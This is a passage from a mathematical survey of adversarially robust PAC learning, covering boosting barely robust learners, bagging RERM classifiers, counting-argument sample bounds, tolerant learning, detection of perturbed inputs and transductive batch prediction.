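| 5% | just under 50% | no number is enough |

At 4.9%, the final vote combines about seven million classifiers. The learner must also keep its natural error below the limit on every distribution that the two layers of boosting produce, not just on the original one.

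### Above β/2, boosting can fail

In an unseen triple, a classifier can be robust on the enlarged set only by guessing one label for all three points. The following learner guesses just often enough to reach a given share β, using a number p slightly above β.

1. If a triple occurs in the training data, give all three of its points the observed label.
2. For every other triple, decide at random whether to guess. With probability p, pick plus or minus by a fair coin toss and give that label to all three points.
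3. Otherwise, label the plus point plus and the minus point minus, and give the middle point either label.

On the triples it has seen, the classifier is constant and right. On an unseen triple, step 2 makes it constant but wrong half of the time, while step 3 makes it right on the natural input but not constant. If the unseen triples have total probability q, then on average

share of inputs with a constant label on the enlarged set = (1 − q) + pq ≥ p, and

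natural error = pq/2 ≤ p/2.

A barely robust learner has to meet its guarantees with high probability, not just on average. This learner does, as does the learner that guesses only the middle labels, because each triple missing from a large training sample usually has a small probability. With m training examples, by the same variance bound, each quantity is worse than its average by more than t with probability at most 1/(4emt²).

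Let p = β + t. With probability at least 1 − 1/(2emt²), the classifier is constant on the enlarged sets of at least a fraction β of the inputs, and its natural error is at most β/2 + 3t/2. We can make t as small as we like by using more examples. For β = 0.1 and any distribution over the triples, about 331,000 examples are enough for a natural error of at most 5.5% with probability 95%.

So for any β, the class has a barely robust learner whose natural error is as close to β/2 as we like. But no learner for this class gets a robust risk below one half, so no boosting method can either, including β-RoBoost. If we run β-RoBoost with β = 0.1 and far more triples than examples, thirty rounds cover about 96% of the inputs, but about half of the covered inputs get the wrong label.

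The two arguments settle every case except a natural error of exactly β/2. The same limit holds for more than two labels, because the boosting argument does not depend on the number of labels and the triples remain a counterexample when other labels exist but no rule assigns them.

Even if a learner's natural error is above β/2, another method may still learn its class robustly. Montasser's result on bagging shows that any class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly.

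### The answers to the two questions

The answer to the first question is yes for β above 2/3 and no for β below 2/3. When β is above 2/3, 1/3 is below the limit β/2, so the two layers of boosting work. When β is below 2/3, the limit is below 1/3, so the triples have a learner with share β and a natural error of at most 1/3, but no learner with a robust risk of 1/3.

The answer to the second question is also no for β below 2/3. If we could lower the natural error below β/2 while keeping β fixed, we could boost the resulting learner, and the triples would be strongly robustly learnable.

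The answer to the second question stays no up to β = 5/6, but showing this between 2/3 and 5/6 requires a different example. Let γ = 1, and let the inputs come in groups of six points at −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with different groups far apart. Every rule labels 0 and 1 plus, and 2 and 3 minus. In each group, a rule labels −1 and 4 either both plus or both minus. If they are plus, only −1 and 0 can be natural inputs, because each of the other points is within distance 1 of a point with the opposite label. If they are minus, only 3 and 4 can be.

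A classifier that labels −1, 0 and 1 as plus and the other three points as minus has zero robust risk against the original adversary, and it needs no training data. But the enlarged sets of 0 and 3 both contain 1 and 2, so a classifier can be constant and right on only one of these two sets. In an unseen group, a learner has no information about which one matters. When many groups are equally likely, no learner can be constant and right on the enlarged sets of much more than half of the inputs. A learner that is constant on the enlarged sets of a larger share β of the inputs must be wrong on about β − 1/2 of all inputs.

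A learner can bring its natural error as close as we like to β − 1/2, but no method can bring it lower without reducing β. To get this close, the learner gives all six points one random label in a fraction 2β − 1 of the unseen groups, and in the rest it guesses only the shared label of points 1 and 2. Its natural error can therefore be below 1/3 when β is below 5/6.

When β is above 5/6, the barely robust learner can be wrong on up to 1/3 of natural inputs and still be boosted. Its classifier is constant on more than 5/6 of the enlarged sets, so it is both constant and right on more than 5/6 − 1/3 = 1/2 of them. α-Boost can then work on the enlarged sets directly, which makes the natural error small and brings β close to 1.

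### Taking labels from a first classifier

Accuracy on natural inputs usually requires labelled data, but most of the boosting can run without true labels. In β-URoBoost, an initial classifier g labels the data for all later rounds. With β = 0.1 and a target risk of 0.1, only one of 31 calls needs true labels.

In the simplest case, g classifies every unperturbed input correctly, even if an adversary can fool it on all of them. The algorithm uses g only to label unperturbed inputs, so every label is correct. Any barely robust learner can then train on these labels, so g needs no robustness for the boosting to start.

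If g makes mistakes, the learner has to tolerate them. Blum and colleagues define a noise-tolerant barely robust learner for this purpose. It has to succeed for every robustly realizable distribution and every labeller g that is wrong on at most some fixed share of natural inputs. Given examples labelled by g, it must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier h that meets the usual robustness condition with share β and has

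Pr( h(x) ≠ c(x) ) ≤ Pr( g(x) ≠ c(x) ) + ε′.

g's mistakes can fall anywhere, even all in one small region, which is harder to tolerate than labels flipped at random.

The published risk bound is too low because filtering can concentrate g's mistakes in the later rounds. If g is wrong on a share ν of natural inputs, those mistakes can add as much as ν to the risk in every round. Over T rounds, this gives

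robust risk ≤ Tν + ε′/β + (1 − β)^T,

where the published bound has ν/β instead of Tν.

Extra rounds do not solve the problem. Each round may add ν to the risk, but it is guaranteed to cover only a further βu of the inputs when a share u is still uncovered. The bound therefore stops improving once u falls to about ν/β. In the earlier example, where β and the target risk are both 0.1 and ν = ε′ = 0.0025, no number of rounds brings the bound below about 0.14.

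For a target risk ε, it is enough to have

ν ≤ βε/(4 ln(2/ε)),

which in the example is one mistake in 1,200 natural inputs. When only ε/2 of the inputs remain uncovered, these mistakes can make up 1.7% of the training data, so the learner must tolerate that much noise.

The two-layer version is harder to combine with labels from g. α-Boost shifts weight towards the training examples that its classifiers get wrong, so an example that g mislabelled may end up with much of the weight. The weighted data may then no longer be robustly realizable, in which case the learner's guarantee would not apply.

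### How many labels are needed?

In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) divide the work similarly, but without a barely robust learner. They train an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, use it to label a larger unlabelled sample, and train a robust learner on the result. The unlabelled sample must be about as large as the labelled sample a robust learner would otherwise need.

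The number of labels needed can be much smaller. It is d/ε, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the failure probability. Here d is the simpler alternative to the robust shattering dimension, and it is the largest number of points whose whole perturbation sets can take any combination of labels. For the triples, d is zero. A learner has to see whether the plus point or the minus point occurs in each triple, but it does not need the label.

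For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely triples, those not yet seen after about 2,300 unlabelled inputs have 10% of the probability on average. Guessing their middle labels fails half of the time, so the robust risk is about 5% without any labels. With infinitely many triples, no fixed number of examples, labelled or unlabelled, is enough for every distribution.

The bound for this method also multiplies g's mistakes by only 2, while the bound for β-URoBoost multiplies them by the number of rounds, which is 30 in the example. On data labelled by g, the true rule c has a robust risk of at most ν. A robust learner that comes within s of the best rule in the class therefore has a risk of at most ν + s on those data, and at most 2ν + s against the true labels. But this method requires a robust learner for the whole class that tolerates wrong labels, whereas β-URoBoost builds its robust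 classifier from a much weaker learner.

In the agnostic setting, even the best rule has some robust risk η, and g may be wrong on a fraction of about η of the natural inputs. The best rule then has a robust risk of up to 2η on the data labelled by g, and comparing the final classifier with the true labels adds another η. Attias and colleagues thus prove a guarantee of 3η + ε, using a number of labels proportional to d/ε². They also show that no method using only a number of labels proportional to d can guarantee a factor below 3/2 on η. Reaching η + ε takes a number of labels that grows with the robust shattering dimension, which can be infinite even when d is zero.

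Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, get comparable numbers from a simpler algorithm, but their learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule does against a slightly stronger adversary.

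## When can strong robustness be learned without a barely robust learner?

If a class of rules has finite VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε examples are enough for strong robustness against any perturbation set. The learner runs RERM on many random parts of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by vote, so it doesn't need a barely robust learner.

### Why one rule from the class may not be enough

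*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* proved in 2019 that finite VC dimension is enough for strong robustness to be learned, but with many more examples. It also showed that returning a rule from the class that fits the data, which works in ordinary learning, can fail against an adversary.

The counterexample has 3m natural inputs, all labelled plus, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one rule that labels everything plus except one hidden point in each chosen input's perturbation set. No two rules share a hidden point. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, because shattering two points would take two different rules that both label the first point minus.

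Let the distribution be uniform on 2m of the inputs. The rule whose hidden points all belong to the other m inputs has zero robust risk. A proper learner (one that must return a rule from the class) with m examples has seen at most m inputs, and at least half of those it hasn't seen can occur. Any rule it returns fails at m inputs. On average over the choice of the 2m inputs, at least m/2 of these can occur, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Joining such classes for all m gives one class of VC dimension 1 on which every proper learner fails, however much data it has.

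A majority vote of any three different rules from the original class solves the problem. The rules have no hidden point in common, so the vote is plus everywhere and has zero robust risk, but it isn't a member of the class.

The 2019 learner also used a vote. It replaced each training example with all of its perturbations and ran α-Boost on the result, with RERM classifiers as voters. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of examples was d·d*/ε, where d* is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of rules that can produce every combination of labels as the input varies. It can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so for d = 10 the product d·d* can reach 20,470. The learner also made on the order of n^d calls to RERM for n training examples, or about 10³⁰ for d = 10 and n = 1,000.

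### Bagging RERM classifiers

In August 2026, Montasser replaced this procedure with bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With n training examples, it works as follows.

1. Pick a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
3. Run RERM on the examples drawn.
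4. Repeat these steps until there are N classifiers, with N of order d* + ln(1/δ), and output their majority vote.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk of the vote is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The perturbation set does not appear in this bound because, to defeat the vote, the adversary needs one point z at which half of the classifiers are wrong, whereas against a single classifier it could pick whichever perturbation works best. Suppose we fix a perturbation φ(x) for every input x in advance. A RERM classifier is right at φ(x) for each of its training examples x, so it makes no training errors on these perturbed inputs, and it comes from a class of VC dimension at most d. By standard VC theory, it is then rarely wrong at φ(x) for a new x. This holds for any φ, including the one that sends each x to the point where RERM classifiers are wrong most often. So for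 most inputs, only a small share of the classifiers is wrong even at the worst point.

The dual VC dimension d* now affects only the number of calls. The N voters have to represent the whole population of possible RERM classifiers at every point at once, and a random sample of size on the order of d* is enough.

Montasser also proves that fewer than d* calls can be too few, regardless of the number of examples. In his construction, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1. Suppose the learner has obtained d* − 1 classifiers, an even number. Then there are two points with opposite correct labels to which each classifier gives the same label, half of the classifiers giving minus and half plus. No way of combining the classifiers can separate these points. The construction scrambles the points so that the learner cannot tell them apart in any other way, and it makes the class so large that the true rule is unlikely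 to be among the classifiers returned. With probability at least 1/3, the robust risk then exceeds 1/5.

For d = 10, such a class takes at least 2,047 calls, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is enough. But this is a worst-case bound, and it applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. For linear classifiers, d* equals d.

### The counting argument

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof that uses a different resampling method, which keeps each training example with probability 1/2. The exact version of the learner runs RERM on every subset of the training data and takes the majority vote. The proof is short, and nearly all of it follows.

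We start with m examples on which some rule in the class makes no robust errors. For each example, we build the vote from the other m − 1 and test it on the one left out. Suppose this test fails for q of the m examples. For each of these, we choose a perturbation zᵢ at which the vote is wrong.

If the test fails for example i, at least half of the subsets without i, and so at least a quarter of all subsets, give classifiers that are wrong at zᵢ. Over all 2^m subsets, the classifiers are therefore wrong at an average of at least q/4 of the q points. At least one subset in 16 must then give a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them, since otherwise the average would be below q/4.

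A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, at most (eq/d)^d for q ≥ d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m/(16(eq/d)^d) different subsets. But RERM handles every example in its subset robustly, so a subset that produces this pattern cannot contain any of the examples that the pattern gets wrong. At most 2^(m − q/5) subsets leave all of those out. Comparing the two numbers gives

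2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, and the inequality is false for all q ≥ 60d. So at most 60d of the m tests fail.

A new input is no different from an example left out at random, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/m. For d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring this bound down to 10%. The proof uses only one perturbed point zᵢ for each failed test, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets. To get a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes on initial segments of the data and take a majority of those votes. They also show that a random selection of subsets can replace the full list, again with a number of calls that depends on d*.

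Ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary can't change anything, so no learner can improve on order d/ε examples for all perturbation sets. In the worst case over distributions, then, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. On a particular distribution, the factor can be much larger. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro cite a 2018 result on two spherical Gaussian clusters in k dimensions, where a constant number of examples suffices for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least about √k, up to a logarithmic factor.

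A version of the counting argument also covers some proper learners. Suppose that for any collection of rules, the class contains a rule that matches their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them differ from it. A learner that returns this rule instead of the vote needs about k·ln k times as many examples. The class with the hidden points has no such k, because a rule that matched the vote wherever the majority was large enough would have to label every point plus.

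### What remains of the impossibility result

No learner gets its robust risk below one half on the triples. They have infinite VC dimension, because the rules label the middle points in every possible way. A class of finite VC dimension could not replace them, because every such class has both a strongly robust learner and a barely robust learner for any perturbation set.

Infinite VC dimension doesn't rule out robust learning. If the class contains every possible rule and the adversary can replace any input with any other, a robustly realizable distribution has only one label, and a single example is enough to learn it. The equivalence proved by Blum and colleagues is therefore informative as a test of learnability only for classes of infinite VC dimension, some of which are robustly learnable while others are not.

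Finite VC dimension can still be far too large for the available data. If we keep only N of the triples, the VC dimension is N, and a bound of order N/n guarantees nothing with fewer than N examples. No other method does better there. When all N triples are equally likely and nothing is known about the middle labels, the best possible expected robust risk is half the probability of the triples not yet seen. For a million triples this gives:

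| Training examples | Best expected robust risk |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49.5% |
| 100,000 | 45.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.4% |
| 3,000,000 | 2.5% |

The impossibility result therefore still holds for the amount of data needed. The coin-tossing learner needs only about 740 examples to be reliably robust on 45% of the natural inputs against the original adversary, whatever N is. Suppose a boosting method could bring any such learner to a robust risk of 10% with M examples, where M depends on the learner's guarantee but not on the class. On a class with N = 100M triples, those examples would cover at most 1% of the triples, so the method's expected risk would be at least 49.5%.

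β-RoBoost does have a data requirement of this kind, because it starts from robustness on the enlarged set. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a natural error of at most 0.005, 1.2 million examples were enough for a robust risk of 10%. That number is the same whether the class has VC dimension ten or ten billion. On N triples, any barely robust learner that accurate must itself need a number of examples that grows in proportion to N.

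A barely robust learner remains useful when a class has finite VC dimension d but d is far above the number of training examples n, as it can be for large neural networks. Bounds of order d/n then give no guarantee, but a training method that works well on the data at hand might still meet the barely robust condition with a moderate number of examples. We can't tell from the VC dimension whether it does.

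### Four tools to build from

RERM solves an optimization problem on the training data and has no guarantee about new inputs. On infinitely many triples, it is easy to carry out because it only has to copy the labels it has seen to the middle points, but no vote of its classifiers learns the class. A barely robust learner does have a guarantee about new inputs, which is enough for boosting in any class if the natural error is small enough.

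RERM, however, has to be exact. The counting argument fails if a classifier can be wrong near its own training examples, so it doesn't cover adversarial training that leaves robust errors on the training data, even if a perfect rule exists. By contrast, a barely robust learner can fail on 90% of the inputs in every round, and its classifiers can come from any class.

We can also start from less specialized tools, such as an ordinary learner, which only has to fit labelled points. If each input has only a few perturbations, we can add them all to the training data with the right labels. Any rule in the class that fits this larger dataset without error is a RERM solution. With the ten-word texts from which an adversary may delete one word, 1,000 texts become 11,000 training points. But an image with 3,072 pixel values, each of which may move up to eight steps in either direction, has up to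 10³⁷⁸⁰ perturbed versions, which is too many to list.

Another is an attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled input and either finds a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. Real attacks can find such perturbations but can't confirm that none exist. With a perfect oracle, the learner doesn't need to know the perturbation set. It can attack its current rule on the training data, correct the rule after each successful attack, and stop when no attack succeeds, which again gives a RERM solution. The number of corrections depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best learner must make when an adversary chooses the points one at a time. This dimension is nine for a class of 1,000 different cuts on the line and infinite for the class of all cuts, although both classes have VC dimension 1. *Robust Online Learning*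 shows that a similar dimension determines what is learnable when the adversary also chooses the natural inputs.

| Tool | What one call provides | Route to strong robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | a rule that fits given labelled points | list the perturbations to obtain RERM, then bag |
| Perfect attack oracle | a successful perturbation, or proof that none exists | correct the rule until no attack works to obtain RERM, then bag |
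| RERM | the rule with the fewest robust errors on the training data | vote of about d* classifiers |
| Barely robust learner | a classifier with small natural error and a robust region of share β for the enlarged set | cascade of ln(2/ε)/β classifiers |

Bagging also improves the first two routes, because they use RERM. Montasser notes that it reduces the number of calls to a perfect attack oracle from exponential to polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

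### When no rule is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, the learner aims for a robust risk of at most R* + ε, where R* is the robust risk of the best rule in the class.

A 2019 reduction by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro turns a learner for the realizable case into one for the agnostic case. It first runs RERM once on the training data. The examples that the resulting rule classifies robustly form the largest subset on which any rule in the class makes no robust errors. The reduction then runs α-Boost on this subset, with the realizable learner as the weak learner, until the vote makes no robust errors there. The vote therefore makes no more robust errors on the full training set than the best rule in the class, and the compression argument extends this guarantee to new inputs. With bagging as the weak learner, the procedure makes on the order of d*(ln n + ln(1/δ)) calls to RERM, and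 its robust risk exceeds R* by roughly √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the reduction and its logarithms. They use the share of classifiers that vote plus as a score. At the worst perturbation of a typical input, the share of wrong votes is on average not much more than R*. But a majority vote fails as soon as half of the votes are wrong, so an average of 5% wrong votes could mean that the majority is wrong on 10% of the inputs. If instead we picked the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the expected robust risk would equal the average share of wrong votes, 5%. Some fixed threshold must do at least as well, and the learner finds a good one on a third of the data that it has set aside. The final risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

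√(R*·s) + s, where s = (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 130,000 examples, s is 0.0001. If R* is 4%, the expression equals 0.0021, about a fifth of the bound without R*, which is √s = 0.01.

The equivalence extends to the agnostic setting by replacing bagging in the 2019 reduction with a barely robust learner. But the reduction must first find the largest subset of the data on which some rule is perfect. RERM does that in one call, whereas the only evident way to do it with a barely robust learner is to try subsets. If 50 of 1,000 examples must be removed, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose them.

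Another problem with running β-RoBoost directly on such data is that each round keeps the inputs that earlier classifiers did not cover, and these may include all the inputs on which the best rule fails. If R* is 5% and 10% of the inputs are still uncovered, the best rule could fail on half of the next round's data. The definition of a barely robust learner includes no guarantee for this case. In his 2023 thesis, Montasser leaves open what such a learner should guarantee in the agnostic setting.

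## Which other guarantees for a larger perturbation set carry over to a smaller one?

Tolerant learning, attack detection and batch prediction each use an assumption about a larger perturbation set to prove a guarantee for a smaller one. Unlike β-RoBoost, they don't increase the share of inputs on which the guarantee holds.

| Result | Assumed for the larger set | Obtained for the smaller set |
|---|---|---|
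| β-RoBoost | classifiers constant on a share β of the inputs, with few natural errors | any chosen robust risk |
| Tolerant learning | a rule in the class with robust risk R | robust risk of at most R + ε |
| Detection | a detector that fails on a share R of the inputs | a classifier with robust risk of at most R |
| Batch prediction | a rule in the class with robust risk R | error rate of at most 2R + ε on a perturbed batch |

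### Tolerant learning

A tolerant learner must withstand perturbations up to radius r, but it is compared with the best robust risk that any rule in the class achieves at the larger radius (1 + a)r. The motivation is that users rarely have a reason to insist on one exact radius, such as 8/255 rather than 8.8/255.

How much this weakens the guarantee depends on the data. In the two-point example, 0 is labelled plus, 2.5 is labelled minus and r = 1. For a = 0.2, the cut at 1.25 still has zero robust risk at radius 1.2, so a tolerant learner must also get close to zero. For a = 1, the balls of radius 2 overlap, so no classifier has a robust risk below one half at that radius. A tolerant learner may then fail at one of the two points, even though some classifier has zero robust risk at radius 1. β-RoBoost can still reach zero robust risk at radius 1, because each of its classifiers has to be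 constant within distance 2 of only some of the inputs.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced tolerance in 2023, when the best known bound for exact robustness grew exponentially with the VC dimension d. Their bound grew linearly with d, with the number p of input dimensions and with log(1/a), but the learner relied on an intricate compression scheme. In the same year, Bhattacharjee and colleagues got by with RERM alone, for classes that meet an extra regularity condition. In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues dropped that condition with a method of two steps:

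1. Run RERM once on the training data, at radius (1 + a)r.
2. To label z, take the majority label of the resulting rule, by volume, over the ball of radius ar around z.

Suppose this smoothed classifier mislabels some z within r of x. The rule from step 1 is then wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. The small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + a)r around x and fills a share (a/(1 + a))^p of it. So the rule is wrong on at least

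½ · (a/(1 + a))^p

of the larger ball. RERM can easily miss single bad points near new inputs, but it rarely misses regions of this size. A finite set of k well-chosen points in each large ball hits every such region, and against k perturbations per input RERM needs only about d·log k/ε examples. (The k points appear only in the proof, so the learner does not have to know them.) Up to logarithmic factors, this gives a sample size of

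(d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/a)) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

For an image with 3,072 pixel values and a = 1, the term p·log(1 + 1/a) is about 2,100, so the bound is about 2,000 times d/ε. A variant that copies the label of the nearest point on a fixed grid also works in the agnostic setting.

The smoothed classifier usually lies outside the class, and Ashtiani and colleagues prove that tolerance cannot in general make proper learning possible, where the learner must output a rule from the class. Their counterexample is a class of VC dimension 1 on the line. Each rule labels everything plus except for sequences of minus points that converge to some of the natural inputs, at distances r/q, r/q², r/q³, ..., with a different prime q for each rule. A rule that fails at such an input fails at every radius, however small, so comparing it with rules at a larger radius does not make the task easier. The majority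 step removes these failures from every rule in the class because the minus points have a total length of zero.

Under the 2026 bounds, tolerance is no longer needed to keep the number of examples low. Montasser points out that bagging needs on the order of d/ε examples at the exact radius, whatever p and a are. Hanneke and Shaeiri reach the rate of ordinary learning in the agnostic setting as well. Tolerance can still save computation, because the 2025 method calls RERM once, whereas exact robustness can take d* calls in the worst case. The 2025 method's output also stays close to a rule from the class, while bagging returns a vote of many rules.

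### Detecting perturbed inputs

A detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. It succeeds at x for radius 2γ if it labels x itself correctly and, at every other point within 2γ of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector for radius 2γ yields a classifier for radius γ whose robust risk is no higher than the detector's, even though the detector can reject a perturbed input without identifying its correct label.

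To label z, the classifier first runs the detector on z and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the ball of radius γ around z for any point that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that point. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose the detector succeeds at x and the adversary moves x to some z within γ. If the detector labels z, the label is right, because z is within 2γ of x. If it rejects z, the search for an accepted point within γ of z will succeed, because x is such a point. Any point the search finds is within γ of z, and therefore within 2γ of x, so its label is also right. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect k errors can correct k/2 errors.

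The proof also works for perturbations that aren't defined by a distance, as long as the detector is robust on the enlarged perturbation set. Tramèr left open the case of adversarial patches, where the adversary may overwrite one small square of an image. In this case, the enlarged set contains all images that differ from x only within two such squares, so a detector robust to two patches gives a classifier robust to one.

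#### Comparison with the selective classifier

The selective classifier G, which labels z only if h is constant within γ of z, performs the opposite conversion. If h is robustly correct at x for radius γ, then G is a successful detector at x for radius 2γ. It accepts x, because h is constant within γ of x. For any z within 2γ of x, the midpoint of x and z is within γ of both. If G labels z, it therefore gives the label that h gives the midpoint, which is right. (Tramèr states this direction for any metric, but it needs a midpoint, as the doubling of the radius did.)

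In the two-point example, β-RoBoost makes no progress with the selective classifier built from the cut at 1.25. But that selective classifier is a perfect detector for radius 2, since it labels 0 and 2.5 correctly and never gives a wrong label to a perturbation of up to 2. Tramèr's search then recovers a classifier that is robust at radius 1.

β-RoBoost asks for more because it needs to know which inputs a classifier has dealt with. A classifier built by Tramèr's search always returns some label, right or wrong, so a cascade could not pass the remaining inputs on to a later stage. If the detector succeeds on 10% of the inputs, the classifier is only guaranteed to be robustly correct on the same 10%.

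#### What published detectors implied

For a neural network, finding a point in a ball that the detector accepts is a hard optimization problem, so the construction is not a practical defence. But it uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data, so lower bounds on the number of examples needed for robust classification also apply to detection at twice the radius. Results about computing time, such as that of Bubeck and colleagues, do not carry over, because the construction can require a hard search.

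Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45. The best known classifier had 30% at that length. Another detector was tested on handwritten digits at a length of 8.9, which exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks not designed against the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences.

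Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proved, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% certified robustness at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

### Labelling a batch of perturbed inputs

In transductive learning, the learner receives n labelled training examples together with n unlabelled test inputs, and it has to label only those. The adversary perturbs the test inputs beforehand, knowing the learner and all the data. For this setting, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, proposed a learner that searches the class for a rule with two properties:

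- For each training input x, the rule gives the correct label to all of U⁻¹(x).
- For each perturbed test input z, the rule is constant on U⁻¹(z), whatever the label.

It then labels the test inputs with this rule. The original of z is somewhere in U⁻¹(z), so the rule gives z and its original the same label. Every error on a perturbed test input is therefore also an error on a natural one, and a standard counting argument finishes the proof. Fix one way of labelling all 2n natural inputs, and split them at random into training and test halves. The probability that the training half contains no errors while more than a share s of the test half is wrong is at most 2^(−sn). A class of VC dimension d allows at most about (2n)^d labellings, so with probability at least 1 − δ

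error rate on the perturbed test inputs ≤ (d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this is 1.5%.

The enlarged set is needed to ensure that the search succeeds. If z is a perturbation of x, then U⁻¹(z) is part of the enlarged set of x. A rule with zero robust risk for the enlarged set therefore passes both tests whatever the adversary does, but a rule with zero robust risk for U may not. In the two-point example, suppose the adversary moves 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 1.5. The rule must be constant from 0 to 2 and from 0.5 to 2.5. These intervals overlap, so the rule must give 0 and 2.5 the same label, which contradicts the training data. The search therefore fails, even though the cut at 1.25 labels both perturbed inputs correctly.

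If the best rule has a nonzero robust risk R for the enlarged set, the learner picks the rule that comes closest to passing, and the bound becomes 2R plus a term of order √(d/n). One R accounts for errors on natural inputs and the other for test inputs around which the rule is not constant.

#### What the batch contributes

In ordinary learning, a method for batches also works for single inputs, because the learner can fill the rest of the batch with training inputs. Montasser and colleagues explain that this conversion fails here because the guarantee concerns batches in which the adversary had to commit to perturbations that cause errors across the whole batch. If all but one of the inputs are filler, the adversary can choose a perturbation that makes the prediction wrong for the remaining input.

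They left open whether a batch learner could compete with the best rule for U itself, and whether a learner for single inputs could reach a bound linear in d. The 2026 results settle both questions. Bagging achieves a bound linear in d for single inputs and needs a robust rule only for U. If we apply its vote to each member of a batch separately, the robust risk bounds the expected error rate on the batch.

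The batch method has some advantages where its stronger assumption holds. It returns a single rule from the class, which no learner for single inputs can do in general. It also tolerates an adversary who perturbs the training inputs, as long as their labels remain correct. Its constants are smaller too. For d = 10 and 10,000 examples, it bounds the expected robust risk by 1.5%, compared with 6% for the counting argument of Hanneke and Shaeiri.

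#### Batches with rejection

*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the batch learner reject perturbed inputs as well. For balls of radius γ, its theorem assumes a rule with zero robust risk only at radius 2γ/3, instead of 2γ. But the guarantee applies only if the learner finds a suitable rule, which it may not.

Let q be the point a third of the way from x to its perturbation z. The proof needs a rule that is constant within γ/3 of q, and the assumption ensures that one exists. Since the learner is not given q, it searches for a rule that is constant within γ/3 of every point within 2γ/3 of z. In ordinary space, such a rule is constant within γ of z, the same condition that the method without rejection required of test inputs. The search fails again in the two-point example.

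The practical version by Palumbo and colleagues does not depend on this search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report a robust accuracy of 73.9%, against 66.6% for the best earlier classifier without either option. The comparison favors the new method because rejecting a perturbation counts as a success.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Another way to make the problem easier is to weaken the adversary by requiring robustness to most perturbations of each input instead of all. Robey (2022) proposed this in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* and trained such classifiers with considerably less computation than adversarial training requires. A classifier meets the requirement at x if it mislabels a random perturbation of x, for instance one drawn uniformly from the ball of radius γ around x, with probability at most a chosen ρ.

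Proper learning can still fail under this definition. For every ρ below 1, *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) constructs a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn. The construction resembles the class with hidden points. In each of several disjoint balls, all rules mislabel a common region that fills a share ρ of the ball. Each rule also mislabels a small region of its own in some of the balls, which pushes its mislabeled share there above the limit of ρ. If ρ is above zero, a rule in this class can pass at every natural input and still have a robust risk of 100%, because an adversary can always move to the common region.

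The sharp limit at ρ causes the failure. Raman and colleagues show that if the loss instead rises gradually with the share of mislabelled perturbations, minimizing it on the training data works for every class of finite VC dimension.

#### Does it amplify?

In general, robustness to most perturbations does not amplify to robustness against all of them, even with ρ = 0. In the example of triples on the real line with γ = 1, the rules disagree only at the middle points 1, 11, 21 and so on. Without any training data, a classifier can follow the labels all rules share and label the middle points arbitrarily. Around each natural input, it is right at every perturbation except possibly one, which a random draw hits with probability zero, so it is robust to most perturbations at every natural input. But no learner gets a robust risk below one half on this class, because the adversary can choose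 the middle point.

A guarantee for a large enough part of a larger ball can be turned into one for every point of a smaller ball. By the argument for tolerant learning, if a classifier in p dimensions mislabels less than ½ · (a/(1 + a))^p of the ball of radius (1 + a)r around x, then relabeling each point with the majority label in the ball of radius ar around it gives the correct label everywhere within r of x. When the larger ball has twice the radius (a = 1), this limit is 25% of the larger ball in one dimension, 0.05% in ten dimensions, and about one part in 10⁹²⁵ for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

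No method can raise the 25% on the line. Suppose the minus intervals in the triples are (1, 6], (11, 16] and so on. Then the shared labels are wrong on at most a quarter of the ball of radius 2 around any natural input, but by the argument from unseen triples, the robust risk at radius 1 still can't be below one half.

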